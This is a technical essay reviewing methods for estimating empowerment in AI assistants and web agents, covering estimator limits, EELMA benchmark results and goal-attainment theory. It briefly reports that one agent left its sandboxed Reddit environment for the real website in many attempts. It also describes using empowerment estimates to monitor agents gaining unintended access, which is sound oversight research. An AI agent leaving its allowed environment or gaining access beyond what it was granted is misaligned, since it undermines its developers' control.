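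Other estimators have no such cap, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a related limit applies to every method that guarantees a lower bound from samples alone. Suppose a method takes $N$ recorded pairs and returns a number that, with at least 99 per cent probability, is no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the environment. If $N$ is at least 50, then with at least 96 per cent probability that number is no higher than

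$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The proof uses the birthday problem. Suppose 100 recordings show 100 different outcomes. This would almost always happen in an environment with a million equally likely outcomes, but it would also happen about 95 per cent of the time with 100,000. A method with a guarantee therefore cannot report 20 bits from this record, because the true figure could be 16.6 bits. Repeats become likely only when the number of recordings approaches the square root of the number of outcomes, which is why the limit contains $2\ln N$.

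For the twenty switches, this limit allows a bound of 20 bits from about 85 recordings, but a bound of 100 bits requires at least 92 trillion. McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter limit of $\ln N$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions when a method has only $N$ samples from the second. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) applies a version of this result to mutual information and concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the information. Under the stricter limit, 20 bits would take about a million samples.

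These limits assume that nothing is known about the distributions in advance. When a variational estimator chooses its own source distribution, however, the entropy of the actions is known. If a program sets the twenty switches at random, that entropy is 20 bits. The program only has to estimate how much uncertainty about the settings remains after the outcome, and a decoder's average penalty gives an upper bound on that uncertainty. McAllester and Stratos explain that such upper bounds do not face the same limit. A few thousand trials in which the decoder recovers the settings would therefore be good evidence for a value near 20 bits. Recordings of a person don't allow this, because nobody knows the entropy of the person's choices in advance.

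### Estimators without a cap

MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, avoids the cap by using the critic's scores in a different formula:

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

The second term cancels any constant added to the scores, but rare pairs dominate its average of the exponentials. Suppose the current situation determines which of 4,096 equally common futures will follow, which is 12 bits of information. The ideal value of $e^f$ is 4,096 for the right future and zero for the others, so its average over random futures is 1. But if we draw random futures in batches of 256, 94 per cent of batches do not contain the right one, and the average within each of those batches is zero. Almost all the other batches contain it once, which makes the average within the batch 16.

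Song and Ermon prove that the variance of this average is at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$, where $I$ is the true information in nats and $n$ is the number of random samples. In the example, the standard deviation is 4, around a true value of 1. In a related estimator called NWJ, this variance carries over directly to the estimate. For the twenty switches and 256 samples, the estimate's standard deviation would be at least 64 nats, or 92 bits, even with a perfect critic. When the number of samples is large, the variance of MINE grows with the true information at the same exponential rate. Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits how large or small each exponential can be. This reduces the variance but introduces bias, and the estimate can exceed the true value.

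The cap applies to a reported InfoNCE bound, and this variance affects estimators that average exponentials. EELMA and Empowerment via Successor Representations average the critic's raw scores, so neither problem applies to them directly. But averaging raw scores guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information, and after training with the forward InfoNCE loss, the scores can contain an arbitrary offset for each state and action. MINE's second term could in principle measure and remove that offset, but this takes the same average of exponentials, which needs exponentially many samples when the information is large.

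Song and Ermon also propose three tests that do not require knowing the true value. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when someone discards part of the data, and should double for two independent copies of the same system. None of the estimators they tried on images passed all three. Critic-based methods failed the doubling test when the information was high, while methods that model the probabilities directly did poorly when it was low. Similar tests are possible for empowerment in environments of any size. For example, a button that does nothing should score zero, and two independent copies of a control panel should score twice as much as one.

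### The subtraction problem

Contrastive methods for assistants measure the effect of an action by subtraction. If $S$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $G$ the future state,

$$I(A;G\mid S) = I(S,A;G) - I(S;G).$$

In a large environment, much of the future can be predicted from the state alone. Someone in a kitchen will probably still be there a minute later, whatever they do next. Suppose the state provides 12 bits of information about the future, and the state and action together provide 12.1. The action's contribution is the difference, 0.1 bits, so a 1 per cent error in either total is larger than the quantity being estimated. Equal errors in the two totals cancel out, but training does not ensure that the errors are equal.

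Subtracting one InfoNCE bound from another doesn't solve the problem, because both bounds can be close to the cap. Suppose there are 8,192 equally common futures, the state narrows them down to two, and the action decides between those two. The state gives 12 bits of information about the future, and the action adds 1. With 256 candidates, the cap is 8 bits, and perfect critics would give bounds of 7.94 bits without the action and 7.97 bits with it. The difference is 0.03 bits, although the action adds 1 bit.

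The raw scores of perfect critics would give the right answer, 13 minus 12, apart from any offsets. But the small difference between the bounds also reveals a problem in training. A critic that ignores the action has a loss only 0.03 bits worse than one that has learned the action's full effect. Almost all the random candidates come from other situations, so the critic can reject them from the state alone. Training therefore does little to make the critic learn what the action changed.

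The guessing game would test the action better if the candidates had followed other actions in the same state, but states rarely recur in a large environment. Another option is the backward calculation that variational estimators use, which compares the uncertainty about the action before and after seeing the future. With five possible actions, neither uncertainty can exceed 2.32 bits, however much the state reveals about the future. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information in general as a difference of entropies, with a trained predictor for each term, but they acknowledge that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The backward calculation also has less of an advantage when the actions are free text, because their entropy can be large.

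### The size of a meaningful difference

In a continuous environment, the empowerment value depends on how finely the model distinguishes outcomes. For one direction of a Gaussian channel, the capacity is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits, where $\rho$ is the variance the agent can cause divided by the variance of the noise. Halving the standard deviation of the model's noise multiplies $\rho$ by four, which adds about one bit if $\rho$ was already large. A robot with twenty joints that it can control well and independently would gain about 20 bits, even though it can't do anything new.

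The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a robot can control one joint precisely in one posture ($\rho = 1{,}000$) and three joints imprecisely in another ($\rho = 5$ each).

| Posture | Empowerment (bits) | Empowerment with half the noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One joint, precise control | 4.98 | 5.98 |
| Three joints, rough control | 3.88 | 6.59 |

An agent that seeks empowerment would choose the first posture under one noise assumption and the second under the other. Measuring the noise on a real robot would give a reason to prefer one answer, but researchers often assume the noise instead, as Zhao and colleagues do.

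When researchers divide a continuous variable into bins, the estimate still depends on their choices. McAllester and Stratos use the fact that the mutual information between continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values obtained by binning them, so splitting the bins further never lowers the true value. Song and Ermon add that, with a finite sample, the measured value depends on whether the researcher treats the variables as discrete or continuous.

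In text environments, empowerment also depends on which differences count as different outcomes. Suppose a computer responds to every invalid command with an error message that repeats the command. If any difference in wording counts, each invalid command produces a different outcome. If all error messages count as one outcome, the user's choice among invalid commands has no effect.

### Long horizons

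When the input is a whole sequence of actions, a longer horizon can raise the information enough for the limits on large values to apply. A longer horizon usually lowers the information when the input is a single action, as in EELMA, because later actions and events obscure that action's effect.

Suppose a person picks one of two rooms at random at every step. Their current action determines the next room, which is 1 bit of information, but doesn't affect later ones. If the estimator samples the room a random number of steps ahead, at least one, with discount factor $\gamma$, the chance that it samples the very next step is $1-\gamma$. The action then gives about 0.007 bits of information about the sampled room when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.00007 bits when $\gamma = 0.99$, so a horizon ten times longer makes the value about a hundred times smaller. If the recordings cover many buildings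 and each person stays in one, the state's contribution remains large, which makes the subtraction problem worse.

Long horizons matter for actions with lasting effects, such as deleting a file or locking a door. They also matter because the theorem about reward in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applies only when $\gamma$ is close to 1. But the theorem also assumes that the person can reach every state from any starting point. Song and colleagues note in their proof outline that, under this assumption, the distant future no longer depends on the current state or action. The information that a single action carries about the future therefore shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is where the theorem applies.

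An estimator also cannot learn about effects that would have appeared after a recording stopped. In EELMA's tests on websites, successful attempts lasted between 14 and 22 steps on average, depending on the model and site.

### What learned representations leave out

On websites, EELMA compressed page descriptions of up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) to 32 numbers each. If a representation discards information, the true mutual information between actions and represented futures can fall but not rise. The loss may be larger for some states than for others, which can change which states rank highest.

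The contrastive loss rewards features that help distinguish the true future from random ones, as the topic of a page usually does. Whether an order is confirmed or cancelled may matter far more to the customer, but it changes only a few words, so it does little to distinguish that page from thousands of unrelated ones. The reconstruction loss of Zhao and colleagues has a similar weakness with images, because a small object such as a key covers few pixels and adds little to the error.

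Many pages also occur only once in the recordings, so the result of only one action is recorded there. The network has to infer the results of other actions from pages it represents as similar. The estimate therefore depends on which pages those are, and more recordings help only if they include other actions taken on similar pages.

Some consequences of an agent's actions may never appear in the observations, because EELMA learns only from the pages the agent visits. For example, if an agent changes a customer's record in a database but never opens the page that displays it, the observations will not include that change to the true state.

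### EELMA on websites

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on self-contained copies of websites. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on GitLab, Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. To get enough data for the estimator, they added recordings of tasks that a language model had written, but left these out of the performance scores.

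The table shows the results for the three OpenAI models. The discounted reward gives less credit for a success that takes more steps.

| Site | Model | Estimated effective empowerment (bits) | Tasks completed | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 0.51 | 14.4% | 0.063 |
| GitLab | o3 | 0.38 | 12.2% | 0.035 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 11.1% | 0.032 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 14.2% | 0.054 |
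| Reddit | o3 | 0.39 | 17.1% | 0.032 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 4.7% | 0.015 |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.8% | 0.069 |
| Shop administration | o3 | 0.36 | 17.0% | 0.060 |
| Shop administration | GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 9.3% | 0.046 |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 0.69 | 12.8% | 0.066 |
| Shop | o3 | 0.55 | 15.0% | 0.059 |
| Shop | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 15.5% | 0.070 |

These values are small compared with the information a page can give about the future. If the recordings covered 180 equally common tasks that shared no pages, each page would identify its task and so give at least 7.5 bits.

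GPT-4o had the highest empowerment estimate on every site but completed the most tasks only on GitLab. It had the highest discounted reward on three sites, because o3 took more steps on most of them. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 tasks and GPT-4o-mini only 5, yet their estimates were nearly equal, differing by less than the variation between training runs.

Song and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and discounted reward on GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, and no clear relationship in the shop. With four models and no ties, rank correlations can only take values in steps of 0.2, such as 0.8 or 1, so the calculation probably counts repeated training runs of the estimator as separate points. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. With 16 independent points, a correlation at least that far from zero would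 occur by chance more than 10% of the time. The correlation for estimated empowerment was still higher than those for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16) or actions taken (0.09).

### EELMA on customer-service tools

The second test used τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling software tools. Song and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On airline tasks, the empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. This order matched that of the models' discounted rewards, but with three models that would happen by chance one time in six. The success rates ranged only from 28 to 34 per cent of 50 tasks, a difference of three tasks if each model tried each task once.

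On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and got different error messages back, and EELMA counted this variety as influence. Combining both kinds of task gives a correlation of 0.71, but this is based on six points and mixes differences between models with differences between tasks.

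A similar problem appeared in the Reddit test environment, which Qwen2.5-32B left in 43 of 106 attempts, mostly for the real Reddit website or its help pages. Its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of o3 and GPT-4o-mini, although it performed poorly on the tasks.

Better estimation might not fix either case. The agents' actions determined which error message or outside page came next, so the true effective empowerment may also have been high. That would be a conceptual mismatch, or a sign that the model should count all error messages as one outcome. Without a true value for comparison, we cannot tell from the tests how much estimation error also contributed.

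### What the correlation can validate

In a lay summary for ICML, Song and colleagues claim that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance on web browsing and customer service tasks. The exceptions they report make that claim too strong. Even a consistently high correlation would show only that the estimate is a useful indicator of which agents perform well, not that it is accurate. For example, capable agents may write clearer and more consistent actions, which could raise the critic's scores without a matching increase in the agents' influence.

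A low correlation is equally hard to interpret, because it could result from a poor estimate or from a good estimate of something the task did not require. Song and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the shop, where agents had to reason about prices as well as find the right page.

The comparison is also between different agents, whereas an assistant has to compare different states for the same person. An estimator could rank agents correctly and still misjudge which of two rooms gives a person more control. The values also measure the agents' own influence, not that of the people they serve.

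Song and colleagues also found that the estimates stabilised with about half of the recordings. This suggests that more data of the same kind would change them little. However, an estimator that consistently misses a certain type of influence could be just as stable.

### Valid and invalid passwords

One experiment did compare individual actions. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The researchers then compared the estimated influence of valid and invalid entries.

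| Entry | Number of entries | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Valid passwords scored clearly higher than invalid ones, while the difference for usernames was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues suggest that these estimates could help monitor when agents gain more access than their developers intended.

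The negative average also offers a rare way to check the estimates' accuracy without knowing the exact value. An action's true influence cannot be negative, because it is the divergence of the action's futures from the average futures in that state. Unless chance variation in the sampled futures explains the result, the estimates for invalid passwords were too low by at least 0.152 bits on average, which is almost three quarters of the average estimate for a valid password.

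A high score also doesn't necessarily mean an agent has gained control. The divergence is large whenever an action leads to futures that are unusual for that state. If an agent rarely locks itself out of an account, doing so could score as highly as logging in.

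## Can a person's observed behaviour show how much control they could have?

Recordings of a person's behaviour show how much influence the person used, which can be far less than they had. Estimators such as EELMA and Empowerment via Successor Representations learn from such recordings, so they estimate effective empowerment, which Belikov calls "on-policy empowerment".

### Two working doors

Suppose a person walks down a corridor each morning and goes through a door on the left or a door on the right. Both doors work, and each leads to its own room. The capacity is 1 bit, whatever the person does. Because the room always identifies the door, the person's effective empowerment equals the entropy of their choice:

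- If they always go left, it is 0 bits.
- If they go right one morning in ten, it is 0.47 bits.
- If they toss a coin, it is 1 bit.

Someone who knows which room they want and always goes there gets the lowest score, and someone with no preference gets the highest. Mistakes also raise the score. If a person always wants the left room but turns right by mistake one morning in ten, they score 0.47 bits. A sign that prevented the mistake would lower their score to zero, even though they would then reach the room they want every morning.

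The score can also stay the same when a person loses the option they rely on most. Someone who always goes through the left door scores zero, and would still score zero if that door were locked and they kept trying it.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the same reasoning to programmers. The action is the next token the programmer types, $X$, and the result is the future text, $F$. The paper relies on the bound

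$$I(X;F\mid s)\;\le\; H(X\mid s),$$

which means that a token cannot carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability allows. Programmers who type boilerplate, the standard code that many programs share, therefore have low effective empowerment, even though they could type anything. The paper does not treat this low score as a lack of control, but as a sign that the assistant could write the text instead.

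The bound cannot distinguish important choices from trivial ones. In the paper's model, a programmer only adds text, so the finished program contains every token they typed. If $F$ is the whole program, the two sides of the bound are equal, and an unusual variable name can score as highly as an unusual choice of algorithm.

### What counts as the state

Now suppose the person has a meeting in the left room on half of all mornings and in the right room on the others, and always goes to the correct one. If the state describes only the corridor, it doesn't help predict which door they will choose, and the score is 1 bit. If the state also includes a timetable on the wall, the choice can be predicted from the timetable, and the score is zero. The doors and the person's behaviour are the same in both cases.

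Designers of estimators choose whether to include the goal, even if unintentionally. Song and colleagues put goals into their agents' prompts to get varied behaviour, but gave EELMA only the observations and actions. EELMA could therefore count differences between goals as influence, unless the observations revealed the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the language model used to judge predictability is given the code written so far but not the problem the programmer is solving. If it also had the problem, it would probably rate more of the solution as predictable, so the assistant would learn to write longer stretches of it.

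Past behaviour can also reveal a goal. Suppose a person passes ten such corridors in a day and wants the same side each time, but the side varies from day to day. Each of the ten choices scores 1 bit if the state leaves out what the person did earlier. If the state includes that history, the first choice scores 1 bit and the other nine score zero. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* conditions on the current state in its main definition, but on all past states and human actions in its theoretical analysis. The two versions agree only if the current state already contains that history.

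A hidden goal can even make a useless action appear influential. For example, a panel by the entrance might have two unconnected buttons, marked "left" and "right". The person presses the button for the side they want, then walks through the matching door. An estimator that looks two steps ahead and doesn't know the goal would give the button press 1 bit, because the press perfectly predicts the room. But the goal caused both the press and the choice of door. Pressing the other button would not have changed the room, so the true capacity from the button to the room is zero.

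Effective empowerment is normally a lower bound on empowerment, but the bound fails in this example because the recorded association isn't an effect of the action. The 2024 paper's proof of its theorem about reward relies on a similar association. In the long-horizon limit, the proof links a person's action to the future state only through their reward function.

### Unused capacity and influence unrelated to the goal

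Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalise the gap between what people could do and what their behaviour reveals, as part of a longer chain of inequalities. They treat the person's goal $G$ as a random variable that the observer cannot see. The person's series of actions $A$ produces a trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps.

They measure the influence that the person's behaviour generates by directed information:

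$$I(A\to\xi\mid s)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

At each step, directed information counts the information that the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states gave. It doesn't count the effects of later actions toward an earlier one, so the dead buttons add nothing. Empowerment $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the largest directed information that any behaviour could generate, including behaviour that responds to what happens along the way.

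The researchers also define goal revelation, $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, as the amount an observer learns about the goal by watching the trajectory. The gap between empowerment and goal revelation then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)-I(G;\xi\mid s)=\underbrace{\mathcal{E}(s)-I(A\to\xi\mid s)}_{\text{unused capacity}}+\underbrace{I(A\to\xi\mid G,s)}_{\text{influence unrelated to the goal}}.$$

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call these parts the capacity margin and goal-blind influence. Goal-blind influence comes from randomness in how the person pursues a goal, such as mistakes, exploration or a random choice between equally good routes.

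The following table applies the formula to the two doors. In each row, the last three columns add up to the capacity of 1 bit. When the state does not include the goal, effective empowerment is the sum of goal revelation and influence unrelated to the goal.

| Room the person wants | How they choose | Effective empowerment | Goal revelation | Influence unrelated to the goal | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
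| Always left | No mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | Wrong door one time in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Right one time in ten | No mistakes | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Left or right equally often | No mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left or right equally often | Wrong door one time in ten | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Always left | Coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The people in the second and third rows both go right one morning in ten, one by mistake and the other because they occasionally have a reason to. Recordings that show only the doors would look identical for both, so no estimator can tell them apart without information about their goals.

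If the state revealed the goal, effective empowerment would equal the value in the column for influence unrelated to the goal. The score would exclude all purposeful variation and include only mistakes and random choices.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a person with a given goal always acts the same way in the same circumstances, the influence unrelated to the goal is zero. All the influence they generate then reveals their goal, and the rest of the capacity is unused. The researchers consider this typical, because rational pursuit of a goal tends towards deterministic behaviour. They call pursuing a goal and maximising directed information "opposite activities", because maximising directed information requires randomness that pursuing a goal avoids. Real people make mistakes and vary their routes, so recordings of them will usually contain some influence that is related to their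 goals and some that is not.

A person can therefore pursue their goals well and still leave capacity unused. Someone with $N$ possible goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits to pursue them, however much influence the environment offers. In the earlier example of a robot that leaves all four goals reachable, the person has about 3.7 bits of empowerment over three steps but uses only 2 by going straight to their goal. The remaining 1.7 bits come from being able to wait before entering a room, or never enter one. A person uses even less capacity when different goals call for the same action. If the coffee machine and the printer are both in the left room, a person who wants either one goes left.

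### How often the two quantities agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared capacity with the influence a simulated person used when pursuing goals. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of producing five possible outcomes. Each outcome was equally likely to be the goal, and the person picked the action most likely to produce it.

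The average capacity was 0.585 bits, and the person used 0.497 bits of it, or 85 per cent. But the same state had both the highest capacity and the most used influence in only 57.8 per cent of environments. The disagreements were often mild, since the state with the most used influence was on average at the 98th percentile for capacity. Agreement across all the states fell as the environments grew, from an average rank correlation of 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

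These conditions favour agreement because every outcome is something the person might want and the goals vary as much as possible. The simulated person also never acts at random, so if the state had included the goal, their effective empowerment would have been zero in all 50,000 states.

### The case for effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a practical reason for using effective empowerment: researchers have samples of how people currently behave, but not of how they would behave under a more powerful policy. Estimating effective empowerment doesn't require knowing what an untried action would do, because an action with zero probability adds nothing to the average.

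The 2024 paper also argues that the assistant can concentrate on states the person seems to want. This argument matters most when there are many useless options. If the corridor had a thousand more doors, each leading to a different empty storeroom, the capacity would rise from 1 bit to almost 10, and an assistant that maximised capacity could spend its time keeping storerooms unlocked. Effective empowerment would stay the same if the person never used the storerooms.

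Song and colleagues intend their estimate to depend on behaviour because they want to measure how capable an agent is. An agent that cannot find its way through an environment should score lower than one that can.

For an assistant, however, behaviour is an unreliable guide to which options matter. A person may never use a door because they don't want what is behind it, because they don't know about it, or because it was locked the last time they tried. Recordings of their movements look the same in all three cases. Some options are also valuable even when nobody uses them. People may walk past a fire exit for years without using it, and blocking it would not change their effective empowerment until they needed it.

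### Actions nobody has taken

The alternative is to estimate the maximum. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that the search for this maximum varies only how often the agent takes each action. Estimating it therefore requires knowing what every action would lead to, including actions that never appear in the recordings.

Low effective empowerment does not by itself prevent an estimator from finding how much control a person could have. If a person goes right one morning in ten, a hundred mornings contain about ten examples of the right-hand door. An estimator can learn where both doors lead and then reweight them to find the capacity of 1 bit. If the person goes right one morning in a hundred, there is a 37 per cent chance that a hundred mornings contain no example.

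If the person always goes left, the recordings fit very different corridors equally well:

- If the right-hand door leads to the other room, the capacity is 1 bit.
- If it leads to either room with equal probability, the capacity is 0.32 bits.
- If it leads to the same room as the left-hand door, the capacity is zero.

Observing the person go left on any number of additional mornings would not narrow this range. The estimator has to extrapolate, for example by assuming that the right-hand door works like similar doors elsewhere.

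Untried actions can greatly affect an empowerment estimate. In Jung and colleagues' example of 100 actions, 99 have the same outcome, and the optimal source distribution gives half its weight to the one that differs. If nobody has tried that action, half the weight is on an action whose outcome is a guess.

Searching for the maximum can also magnify a model's errors. The search gives more weight to actions whose predicted results stand out, so if the model wrongly predicts an unusual result for an untried action, the estimate rises. Because capacity is a convex function of the transition probabilities, even errors that average out to zero tend to raise the estimate.

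A program that controls a robot or a simulated agent can avoid much of this by trying the missing actions. An assistant cannot make a person walk through the right-hand door, and some actions, such as deleting a file, are too harmful to test. Other sources of evidence also require assumptions. The rules of a game or a building plan may be incomplete. Recordings of other people help only if the same actions would work for this person, and someone in a wheelchair cannot reach a room by the stairs that others use.

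Measuring goal attainment directly still requires extrapolation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to model how a person would act if they pursued goals they may not hold. For example, recordings of someone who has only ever wanted to reach the left room cannot show how well they would find their way to the right room.

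## Does high empowerment mean that people can reach their goals?

High empowerment guarantees that people can reach their goals only under restrictive conditions. The clearest case is a single choice where the person might want any of the possible results and always picks the action most likely to achieve the one they want. Outside such cases, a person can have a lot of influence over their environment and still be unable to reach any of their goals, even if empowerment is estimated exactly.

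### The theorem about reward

The main formal argument in favour of empowerment is Theorem 3.1 of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which links effective empowerment to the reward a person earns:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is the effective empowerment in nats, discounted and summed over time, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average total reward, with a maximum of 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks better actions, from choosing at random at zero to almost always picking the best action at high values. Rearranging the formula gives a minimum average reward of $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$. If $\beta$ is 5 and the effective empowerment is 0.25 nats, the average reward should be at least 0.27.

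The idea behind the proof is that people reveal what they want only when their choices matter to them. If all actions are equally good, a person picks at random, and their actions carry no information about their preferences. So if a person's actions do reveal their preferences, some actions must be better than others, and the person must be earning some reward by choosing them.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

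- **Uniform rewards.** Across the people the assistant might serve, every pattern of rewards over the states is equally likely.
- **Reachability.** The person can eventually reach every state.
- **Noisy rationality.** The person picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward they can expect after that action, given how the assistant behaves.
- **A long horizon.** The discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1.

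Real preferences are not uniform. According to the 2024 paper, non-uniform distributions of rewards need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. But calculating that term requires some knowledge of what people want, and the method was designed to work without that knowledge.

Without reachability, the inequality can fail. Suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ chooses one of two rooms and must then stay there. They are equally likely to prefer either room, so over a long horizon the effective empowerment is close to $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The inequality would then guarantee an average reward of 2.26, which is impossible because the maximum reward is 1.

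The guarantee also weakens as people become more competent, because the minimum reward is divided by $\beta$. It doesn't apply to people who misunderstand what their actions do, because they are not noisily rational in the required sense, and their actions may have a large effect but bring them no reward.

The long horizon causes a more basic problem. Suppose the same person can pick a room at every step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A single step contributes at most about 1 per cent of the total reward, so a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the room they prefer barely more than half the time. The 2024 paper describes the rewards as having a mean of zero, so random choices would earn zero on average, and this person earns only about 0.0008. The effective empowerment is about 0.005 nats, for which the formula gives a lower bound of 0.19 on the reward. The inequality therefore fails even though the example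 satisfies the assumptions. The proof compares the two sides only in the limit of an infinite horizon, where both are zero in this example, so it does not establish the inequality for any finite horizon.

The theorem therefore offers a reason to expect some link between influence and reward, but not a dependable guarantee.

### From goal attainment to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They start with how well a person can attain their goals, and work out how much information this requires:

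$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s).$$

The last three quantities are goal revelation, directed information and empowerment, as defined earlier. The floor $B(s)$ is new and converts goal attainment into bits.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose a person has $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which they can achieve together. An observer who sees which goal the person achieved can guess that this was the goal they were pursuing. If people succeed with an average probability $c$, the guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives the least information that the trajectory must contain for guesses to be this accurate. In its simplest form, for $c$ of at least $1/N$,

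$$B = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $c$. With four goals, the floor is zero at the 25 per cent success rate of random guessing. It is 0.21 bits at 50 per cent, 1.37 bits at 90 per cent and 2 bits at 100 per cent.

The next step holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. This assumes that the assistant has no other source of information about the goal. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, including how the person actually pursues their goals.

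Low empowerment therefore means that a person cannot reliably attain many different goals. If the capacity is only 1 bit, the average success rate for four such goals cannot exceed 81 per cent. But a state can have high capacity even if the person cannot attain any goal.

### When capacity does guarantee attainment

A guarantee in that direction needs further conditions. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove one for a single choice among actions. They assume that each of the $N$ possible outcomes is a goal the person might have, and that the person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want. The average success rate is then at least

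$$\frac{2^{\mathcal{E}}}{N},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the capacity in bits. With four possible outcomes, 1 bit of capacity guarantees an average success rate of at least 50 per cent.

Together with the upper limit from the chain, this means that 1 bit of capacity allows an average success rate between 50 and 81 per cent. Capacity therefore does not determine how often people succeed, even under these favourable conditions. A person who can reach two of four rooms with certainty and the other two not at all has 1 bit of capacity and an average success rate of 50 per cent. A person who reaches whichever of the four rooms they aim for 81 per cent of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three, also has 1 bit.

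The guarantee no longer holds if many outcomes are irrelevant to the person's goals, or if the person does not know which action leads to which outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of each problem.

### Seven irrelevant switches

In the earlier example of the seven switches, a person stands in a central hall with four rooms leading off it and the switches on a board. They have four possible goals, one for each room. At each step, they can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot controls which of these actions work, and the person has three steps.

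If the robot enables only the switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable options. There are $8^3 = 512$ possible trajectories, so the empowerment is 9 bits. But every attempt to enter a room fails, so the person cannot achieve any of their goals.

If the robot enables only the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. There are 13 possible trajectories and the empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. The person can achieve any of their four goals with certainty.

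A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches. Two switches would be enough for this result, since they would give 4.75 bits. The result also holds under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states rather than whole trajectories. The person can leave the board in 64 different settings but can end up in only five places, so empowerment is 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors.

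In general, $m$ switches and $T$ steps give $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits, while $N$ rooms give $\log_2(NT+1)$ bits. The switches' advantage grows without limit as the modeller adds switches or steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments have a similar structure, because human goals are coarse, and few compared with the number of possible states. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is.

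Effective empowerment can avoid this mistake. A person who keeps trying to enter the room they want has no effect while the doors are blocked, so their effective empowerment is zero. When the doors work, it is 2 bits, provided the state does not reveal their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend their criticism to the contrastive method of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. This example doesn't count against that method if the person keeps trying the doors, but it does if they give up and start playing with the switches. Flipping the switches at random would generate up to 9 bits of directed information without bringing the person closer to any goal.

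### A scrambled interface

The other example has two goals and an interface with a button for each. In the working version, pressing a button achieves the matching goal 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise the interface fails, and the failure looks the same whichever button the person pressed. In the scrambled version, each button instead achieves the other goal 90 per cent of the time, but the person still presses the button that matches their goal.

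| Interface | Capacity (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Success rate | Floor from attainment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Scrambled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

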